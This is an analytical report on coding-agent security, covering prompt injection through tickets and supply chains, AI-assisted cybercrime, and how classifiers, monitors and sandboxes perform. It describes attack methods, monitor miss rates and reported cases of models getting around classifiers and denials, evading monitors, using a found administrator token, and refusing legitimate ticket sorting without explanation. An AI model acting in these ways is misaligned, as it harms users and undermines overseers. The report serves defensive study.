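Resistance also left legitimate sorting undone. Opus 5.5 returned no answer to half of the tickets and never said why. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, it still gave no answer to six tickets, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none to four. The visible text must have been enough to trigger those refusals. A vandal could presumably use such text to stop a project's tickets from being sorted.

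No model obeyed any attack once the hidden comments were removed. This was close to guaranteed, because every attack was in a hidden comment and the scoring counted an action only if the same model didn't take it without the comment. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the harmful actions, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop an attacker who writes in visible text. Removing every hidden comment would also remove text that projects depend on for coordination and defense. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden comments from outsiders.

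The zeros are also uncertain, since no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. More importantly, nobody had revised these attacks against the tested models, and the results for adaptive attackers in an earlier section show that such revisions can matter a lot.

### Attacks through the software supply chain

Programmers install packages and editor extensions that other people maintain, and these depend on automated build pipelines. An attacker who gets into any part of this supply chain can reach everyone downstream. In 2025, attackers began using such access to reach coding agents.

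In July of that year, someone slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. Amazon said that a mistake in the attacker's code had stopped it from running and that no customer had lost anything. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have refused the instruction.

In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. These versions stole credentials themselves and also prompted any coding agents on the victim's machine to find sensitive files. The prompt reached each agent as though its user had typed it, rather than through a ticket or web page that the agent might have distrusted.

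Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had a coding agent installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because of its default limits on which folders it could read. Many other agents searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. Overall, the agents delivered data in under a quarter of cases.

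A refusal rate of almost a quarter is far below the 84% to 91% in Anthropic's recent test of prohibited requests. The models in the attack were older, and a request to look for certain files is much less obviously malicious than a request for ransomware. Refusals also varied as the attacker revised the request between releases, and Wiz found that one revision made refusals more common.

Better refusals would have prevented only a small part of the damage, because conventional malware caused nearly all of it. The roughly 20,000 files taken with coding agents' help contained fewer than 100 working secrets, while the whole incident leaked more than 2,000. Someone then used the stolen credentials to make more than 6,700 private projects public.

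#### Cline: the agent obeyed

The clearest case of an agent causing harm by obeying came in February 2026. The project behind Cline, a coding agent, was using Claude to sort its tickets. According to The Hacker News (2026), a misconfiguration had given Claude far more access than the job required, so an attacker could put an instruction in a ticket's title and reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

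On February 17, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in about eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The headline slightly overstates the evidence, since downloads can include automated systems and repeat installations. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, so the confirmed harm is an unwanted program on many machines rather than stolen data. An attacker with the same access could have published far more harmful software.

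The evidence for the agent's role is weaker than the evidence for the release. OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised publishing credential. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" obtained it through the ticket-sorting agent. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traces the theft to the agent and concludes that the attacker copied a security researcher's test exploit before the researcher had chosen to publish it.

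The most damaging known attack through a GitHub ticket put its instruction in a visible title, so Nakibly and Babo's census would have missed it. Nobody has counted how often attacks of this kind occur.

#### hackerbot-claw: two agents refused

Later that month, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of several well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous agent running on a Claude Opus model. If that is true, a Claude model carried out attacks that other Claude models refused to help with.

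Two of the attacker's targets were coding agents. At Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, the attacker opened two tickets containing instructions for the Claude-based agent that sorts them. Hamsen and colleagues, who work there, report that the agent recognised and ignored both attacks and kept sorting tickets. In another project, the attacker replaced Claude Code's rules file, and Claude Code refused the new instructions within 82 seconds. Pillar Security calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it was happening, but Datadog's sorting agent seems to have done so too.

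The attacker had more success against ordinary software. It ran code in another of Datadog's pipelines by exploiting a flaw unrelated to AI, but restrictions on the project limited it to a harmless change on a side branch. Other projects suffered more damage. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the attacker stole credentials that allowed changes to projects, and StepSecurity lists a full takeover of Trivy, a security scanner.

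After the Trivy takeover, the attacker published a malicious editor extension that started a developer's own coding agents and asked them to collect credentials. This resembles the Nx attack. Pillar Security describes what the extension tried to do but does not confirm that any agent complied.

#### Other cases in 2026

Attackers have also published malicious skill files. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc that filled a marketplace with skills meant to make agents install password-stealing software. Datadog Security Labs found another malicious skill, which posed as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. Neither account establishes how many agents followed the malicious instructions.

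In September, the security company Mandiant reported an intrusion that caused more serious harm. According to Trent, an attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. The package stole credentials, and the attacker then released a self-copying program that spread through about 100 of the company's internal projects. Trent doesn't mention any refusal, and the assistant may have had little to refuse, since recommending packages is a normal part of its job.

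By contrast, Plugin4Shell is an attack that researchers demonstrated, and Trent reports no confirmed victims. Four major coding agents could be made to install code that differed from the version a marketplace had reviewed. The flaw was in the harness, which reported that it had installed the reviewed version, so the model received no sign of a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their agents.

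Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a confirmed case in which a Russian-speaking criminal both tricked an AI system and used one. The criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed its credentials to him. These included keys that let the criminal run several companies' models at the victim's expense. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to one.

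### When the user is the attacker

Anthropic reported two large cases of deliberate misuse in 2025. In the first, published in August, one attacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and then to extort them. Particle News reports that the ransom demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000, and that Claude analysed the victims' finances to help set the amounts.

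The second case was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The blog mbgsec (2025) objected that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let outsiders investigate.

Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers that criticism by listing internet addresses and other traces for several cases. It covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026:

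| Attacker | Targets | Harm reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records, and email from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
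| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, and citizen records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 mostly political organisations | Internal access to at least 14, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

In most of these operations, agents did much of the technical work while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says the attackers used familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, and that AI mainly reduced the labour and skill required.

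#### Did refusals slow them down?

Refusals didn't stop these attackers, but the report includes no count of refusals in the hacking cases, so it can't show how much they slowed the attackers. It describes one refusal in a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operators dropped the request and kept producing other material until Anthropic removed the account.

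Anthropic found no hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may well have deterred attackers. However, the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was open only to approved users. Blocked Fable requests also usually go to an Opus model, and attackers did use Opus models. The absence of Fable cases is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that Fable reliably refuses harmful requests.

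Anthropic relied on banning accounts to end the operations it found. Stolen keys make this harder, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys are also a problem for programmes that relax refusals for verified accounts, since a thief might gain the owner's permissions.

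#### The rise in autumn 2026

Attackers can also avoid a company's refusals by using a model that the company doesn't control. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Defenders originally built these frameworks to test their own systems. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

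The NCSC says the frameworks work faster and more thoroughly than people but exploit no new kinds of weakness. It also says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. These points depend little on whether the leading companies' models refuse.

Three weeks before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly discovered software flaws. The two accounts are compatible if attackers have mostly been exploiting old weaknesses more quickly, which is what the NCSC describes. Neither article gives a number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

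### Why incident reports can't give a refusal rate

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes that someone notices and reports

The number of publicly known incidents doesn't show how reliably agents refuse. Ten incidents in a year could come from 1,000 attempts if 2% succeeded and half of those successes were reported, or if 20% succeeded and only 5% of those were reported. In the second case, agents would have failed to refuse ten times as often.

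Each source covers a different part of the question. Nakibly and Babo counted attempts in one kind of hidden text, but they tested the attacks offline and didn't establish whether any had worked on the real targets. Anthropic describes successful operations, but says it picked the most notable and novel ones, so they aren't typical. Anthropic's broader analysis covers 832 accounts that it banned over a year for breaking its cyber rules. About two thirds of them had used AI to write malware, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. But an account usually enters that dataset because someone detected the misuse, so the data may leave out people who gave up after Claude refused, and won't include people who succeeded unnoticed. Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models for that reason.

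Most attackers leave no public record of their failed attempts, so researchers can't count them. The Nx incident is the exception because the attacker uploaded the stolen data to public GitHub pages. This let Wiz examine more than a thousand victims' cases, including those in which an agent had refused.

Refusals are especially easy to miss. After another alert made them suspicious, Datadog's engineers read their agent's output and found that it had rejected two attacks. Maintainers who never read their agent's output wouldn't learn of an attack it had refused, and might not learn of a successful one either. Companies also have a reason to publicise refusals and keep quiet about failures.

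Anthropic could fill part of this gap from its own records. For each account it bans, it could publish how many harmful requests Claude refused before the ban, how many Claude carried out, and how long the account stayed active. Those figures would leave out the attackers Anthropic never caught, but they would show whether refusals had delayed those it banned.

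## How do checks on inputs and actions work, and how much do they catch?

When a model fails to refuse, software around it can still stop the harm. In the developers' own tests, these checks catch most dangerous actions but do worse when an action resembles something the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of the dangerous commands collected from employees' real sessions.

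### One comment and one command

Suppose an agent is fixing the invoice program's dates and opens the comments on the ticket. One comment, from a stranger, tells it to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The comment reaches the agent as a tool result, and the agent would need to run a command to obey it. These are the best-documented checks along the way:

| Check | What it sees | What it can do |
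|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Everything in its context | Ignore the instruction or warn the user |
| Prompt injection probe (Claude Code) | The comment, before the model reads it | Add a warning |
| Auto mode classifier (Claude Code) | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Block the command, and stop the agent after repeated blocks |
| Auto-review (Codex) | A shortened record of the session, including tool results, and the proposed command | Deny the command, and end the agent's turn after repeated denials |
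| Production monitor (GPT-6 Astra) | The model's reasoning, its actions and the conversation | Pause or end the conversation, or alert the customer's security team |

### Training the model to rank its sources

The model reads the comment alongside the user's request, so it can judge whether the two belong together. OpenAI trains its models to do this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes malicious instructions. The training aims to make models resist the attacks but still finish legitimate tasks. OpenAI reports that in tests with GPT-Red, resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

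By these figures, Astra fails about 18 times less often than its predecessor. Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public competitions shows a smaller improvement. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop. Astra was trained against attacks from GPT-Red, so a test that uses GPT-Red may overstate how well it resists attacks. Astra's 8.5% is close to Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% on a nearly identical set of attacks, and well above Claude Fable 5.1's 1.0%.

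### A warning on the incoming text

In Claude Code, a probe scans each tool result before it enters the model's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust it and return to the user's request. The probe doesn't remove the text or stop the run, so the agent can still follow the instructions in it.

Anthropic measured how much the probes help against the stronger Shade attacker, which had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results with thinking on. The share of attacks that survive is the success rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

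| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share of successful attacks that survive | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | about 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | about 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | about 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | about 81% | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes stopped four of every five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need five or six attempts on average instead of one, which helps if someone notices the failed ones.

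The probes were more effective against the older, weaker attacker. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 2.68% to 0.39%, and broken scenarios fell from 27 to 11. Many projects might therefore be safe from a moderately skilled attacker but not from one who has studied them.

### Why two good layers can miss the same attacks

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of separate checks. If the model obeys 20% of attacks and the probe misses 20%, only 4% should get through. But the correct formula is

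P(attack succeeds) = P(model obeys) × P(probe fails to prevent it, given that the model would obey)

The second factor equals the probe's overall failure rate only if the two checks fail independently.

A probe and a careful model can each stop 80% of attacks on their own and still stop only 80% together, if both stop the same ones. For example, if 80 of 100 attacks are obvious and 20 are subtle, a probe that catches only the obvious ones stops 80 attacks on a model that would obey all 100. A more careful model already resists those 80, so adding the probe stops no more, and the 20 subtle attacks still succeed.

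With the probes in place, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was 15.76%. It would have been about 3.9% if the probes had stopped the same share of attacks as they did for Opus 5. The attacks that fooled Sonnet 5 were probably also harder for the probes to recognise.

Another possible explanation is that the probes only add a warning, which may have had less effect on Sonnet 5 than on Opus 5. Fallback may also have affected the comparison, because Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The overlap also isn't fixed, since against the older attacker the probes cut successful attacks on Sonnet 5 with thinking from about 24 to about 7 in 8,000 attempts. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that probes will help one model as much as they help another.

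A single attack can exploit weaknesses in both the probe and the action classifier, although Anthropic argues that an attack on Claude Code must defeat them "independently". The two do work separately, and the classifier never reads the comment that may have fooled the model. But the probe is less likely to flag an instruction to install a package, for example, than a request for passwords, and the classifier is less likely to block the resulting command because it resembles ordinary work. Anthropic's Shade results cover only the probes, so they don't show how many of the attacks missed by the probes the classifier would have blocked.

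### How auto mode judges a command

If the agent obeys the comment, it proposes a command. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve such commands, but users approved 93% of prompts, and many had probably stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14.

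Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search to run without this check, and it lets the agent edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything unchecked.

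The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic published these error rates for the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
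| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting false alarms by about 95%, but it also lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors were independent. The session therefore continues after a block, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

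The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In these actions, Claude had overstepped while trying to help, such as by deleting too much. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

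#### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps out instructions planted in tool results. In the password example, the classifier receives a user's request to fix a date and a command that sends passwords to a stranger. It can block that command without information about why the agent proposed it.

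This design is weaker when the danger is in a file. If the user asks the agent to run the tests and an attacker has poisoned one of them, the classifier may receive only a normal test command that matches the request. By default, it also treats the project the agent is working in as trusted. So auto mode would probably help less against the poisoned tests described earlier than against an open attempt to send passwords elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation with names and numbers. If the agent cancels a job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up.

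In Anthropic's tests of other designs, adding explanations and tool results to the classifier's input made it worse at detecting overstepping. Giving it only the tool calls reduced misses further, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### Is it better than asking the user?

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

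The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful engineer would probably do better. But the gap is large enough that auto mode seems likely to catch more than a user who approves requests out of habit.

Human review would also have caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic's figures imply that testers caught 137 of the 937 commands auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%). People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as Sonnet 5 and the probes seem to have missed the same attacks.

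Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier did worse in outside testing. Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had not seen, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to the examples the company had studied.

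Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result, an 81% miss rate across 128 scenarios that were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted. Many of the risky changes were file edits that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier, so the figure partly reflects actions the classifier never checked. The result fits Anthropic's finding that consent is the classifier's main weakness, but I wouldn't treat 81% as an estimate for everyday work.

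The agent can also bypass its checks. Anthropic found rare cases inside the company in which Claude Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model responses Anthropic monitored. In each case, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

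Codex runs the agent in a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second Codex agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay within the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven. After four of those denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user.

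Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer reads relevant tool results and the agent's messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also inspect files before deciding, though it rarely does. The reviewer may detect that a command came from a stranger's comment, but the comment could also mislead it, so neither design is clearly better in theory.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Users can overrule a denial for one attempt at that exact action, but the reviewer still checks the attempt and may deny it again.

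Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI staff that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Invented cases of an agent overstepping | 90.3% denied |
| Invented prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| The same test with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% denied |

They say that many of the misses in the last row were too minor to deserve a denial. The 90.3% isn't comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because OpenAI invented its cases while Anthropic took its 52 cases from real sessions. The reviewer also can't catch harm that stays inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled it into approving a command, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

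A denial works only if the agent respects it. In test runs that OpenAI started just after a denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 5% of the time, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did.

### One test of both systems

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run the same attacks on Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran them in July 2026, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios.

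| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models, no extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. It is more informative about Auto-review, which let through about 31% of the attacks that had succeeded with full access. That is much worse than the 0.7% miss rate in OpenAI's own test of prompt injections. One likely reason is that Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser, where a harmful action may not count as a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

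Testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacks did not change during the evaluation. An attacker who could practise on either system would probably do better.

### Judging a whole run

Some harm is visible only when a reviewer looks at many actions together. ATBench-Codex, a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests whether models can tell from the record of a complete Codex run whether it was safe. Yang and colleagues tested general models and specialised guard models, which developers train to detect unsafe content. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published scores, which imply that half of the runs were unsafe.

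| Model | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.8% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.2% | 3% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 34.0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly every run, so it caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Llama-Guard-4, a specialised guard model, missed two thirds of the unsafe Codex runs. It caught 60% in a matching benchmark for OpenClaw, an agent that also handles messages and other services, so a guard's ability to judge one kind of agent doesn't fully carry over to another. The hardest Codex cases included compromised packages, destructive changes to a project and misleading reports of success.

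AgentDoG did best, but the laboratory that built it also built the test, and both use the same system for classifying risks. The test used synthetic runs and included only open-weight models. Stronger closed models might do better.

Because serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary work, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 tasks contained it, the rate at which the monitor in OpenAI's simulation flagged Astra. A monitor with AgentDoG's error rates would catch about 58 of them but also flag about 27,600 harmless runs. About one alarm in 480 would be real, and few security teams could check them all. Monitors in real use need a far lower false-alarm rate, and lowering it usually means missing more harm.

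### Monitoring while the agent works

OpenAI's production monitor for Astra checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance, so it can stop a long series of harmful actions, but passwords may already have left the machine by the time it reacts. For some kinds of API request, it can send an alert but can't pause the work.

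OpenAI publishes no miss rate or false-alarm rate for this monitor in everyday use. It says the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has occurred. OpenAI also says the monitor can't replace a well-behaved model, and hopes future models will never trigger it.

Reading the model's reasoning helps monitors distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate sabotage, because the same action can be either. But Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. In OpenAI's tests, monitors were generally worse at judging Astra than Sol, even when they could see everything it did, but they were better at judging Astra when they saw only its actions. When OpenAI told Astra to misbehave without being caught, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors, though this doesn't show that it tends to do so without being told.

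In its September system card, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low rather than very low, because Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Outside evaluators caught these attacks, which Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed. Anthropic says its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

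The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how well oversight would hold up as models become more capable. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so a catch rate measured in tests may not hold in real use. Developers could partly check this by publishing how many of the incidents they later confirmed the monitor had flagged at the time.

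## What do sandboxes, permissions and network limits add?

Sandboxes, permissions and network limits reduce the damage when a coding agent's judgement fails. The classifiers and monitors in the previous section are models too, so an attacker may be able to fool them. In a sandbox, the operating system blocks any file change or network connection outside the limits, and Anthropic points out that this holds "regardless of what the model chose to run". However, agents finish less work under strict limits and can still do harm within them.

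### Which limit stops which harm

Suppose the agent obeys the stranger's comment from the previous section and tries to send out the project's passwords. The command fails if the agent has no network access, or if it can reach only a short list of sites and the address isn't on the list. If the agent never had the passwords, it can't send them.

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
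| Writing only inside the project | Damage to other projects and system files | Deleting or sabotaging the project itself |
| No network access | Sending out secrets, fetching an attacker's code | Harmful code that someone later runs elsewhere |
| A short list of allowed sites | Contact with unknown servers | Leaks through an allowed site that the attacker also uses |
| Narrow credentials | Use of powers the task doesn't need | Misuse of the powers it does need |
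| Human approval | Actions the person recognises as harmful | Actions the person approves without reading |

A network block can work even when the model misses an attack. In the experiment with poisoned projects, every leak needed a connection to the attacker's server, so blocking that connection would have stopped them all.

These controls do little against a malicious user, who can choose looser settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles for Codex, one of which removes the local sandbox restrictions. When the user wants ransomware, protection has to come from the model's refusal and the company's own checks.

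### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex's sandbox is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | On | Off |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The same, once the sandbox is on |
| Network access for commands | Off | No allowed sites at first, once the sandbox is on |
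| When a command needs more | Codex asks for approval | Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox |

A new Claude Code session therefore often relies on the auto mode classifier, while a new Codex session relies first on the operating system. The cloud version of Codex adds further limits. It can use the network during setup to install what the project needs, but by default it goes offline before the agent starts work. It also removes any secrets the user configured for setup.

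Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps even when it is turned on. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those files. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. When the sandbox is unavailable or can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but administrators can make Claude Code exit instead.

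Letting an agent read files freely is less dangerous when its commands have no network access, because they can't send out what they read. Anthropic warns that file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could steal keys, and one that can write anywhere could change the system to regain network access.

Both products also protect some files inside the project. Codex can't change Git's records or its own settings there, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the files Claude Code loads its settings and code from. Otherwise a command could give the agent more access in the next session.

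### Keys that open less

Credentials need limits of their own because they work on other computers, which the sandbox doesn't control. If an agent has the administrator's password for the invoice database, restricting its access to local files won't stop it from changing or deleting invoices, but giving it a read-only account instead would.

An agent can also use a credential without holding it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup for Claude Code on the web. The agent has a limited credential that is valid only with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays the agent's requests. The proxy checks, for instance, that the agent is sending changes to the right branch, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker who stole the agent's credential couldn't use it to log in to GitHub.

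Claude Code can do something similar on a user's machine by giving commands a placeholder and substituting the real secret only in requests to approved sites. But the user has to list each secret and can easily forget one.

### Why rely on limits rather than judgement?

A persistent attacker got through in most of Gray Swan's scenarios even with Anthropic's probes on. Anyone who lets an agent read strangers' text should therefore expect some attack to work eventually, and decide beforehand what the agent could reach when that happens. Companies already limit employees' access in this way, for example by not giving a trusted bookkeeper the administrator's password.

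Enforced limits also work regardless of why the agent fails. A block on writing outside the project protects other projects whether the agent believed an attacker or misunderstood "clean the folder". Limits are also easier to test than a model's judgement, because an engineer can attempt a forbidden connection before the agent starts and see whether it is blocked.

Researchers outside the companies have raised the same concern. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack that ran code through both Claude Code and Codex. They warned that attackers could exploit the broad access these tools need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

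### A written rule against an enforced one

Many teams write their limits in a rules file and trust the agent to follow them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, published in November 2026, the independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri compared such a file with an enforced limit. He gave a 278-word file to four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) and turned off their permission prompts.

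The three agents other than Gemini CLI also worked on projects that tempted them to cross a boundary. One project offered a forbidden route to a service after the permitted route rejected the request. Others contained a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, or advice to install an invented package. Dhuri added the relevant rule to the file for each of these projects. In all but the package projects, he also added a gate, a simple filter that blocked forbidden requests to the service without using a model.

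With the gate in place, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps (3 of 45 without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it). OpenCode made all five attempts, which included 11 requests, and the gate blocked every request. In one run with the rules file, which prohibited using any credential the agent hadn't been given, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route, one of them with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file.

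These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. Even if it halved the rate of attempts from 3 in 45, a study would need about 670 runs with the file and 670 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Claude Code and Codex never tried to cross a boundary in 60 combined steps, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The gate's perfect record is unsurprising because Dhuri wrote its rules for these exact boundaries. In practice, a team would have to anticipate each boundary.

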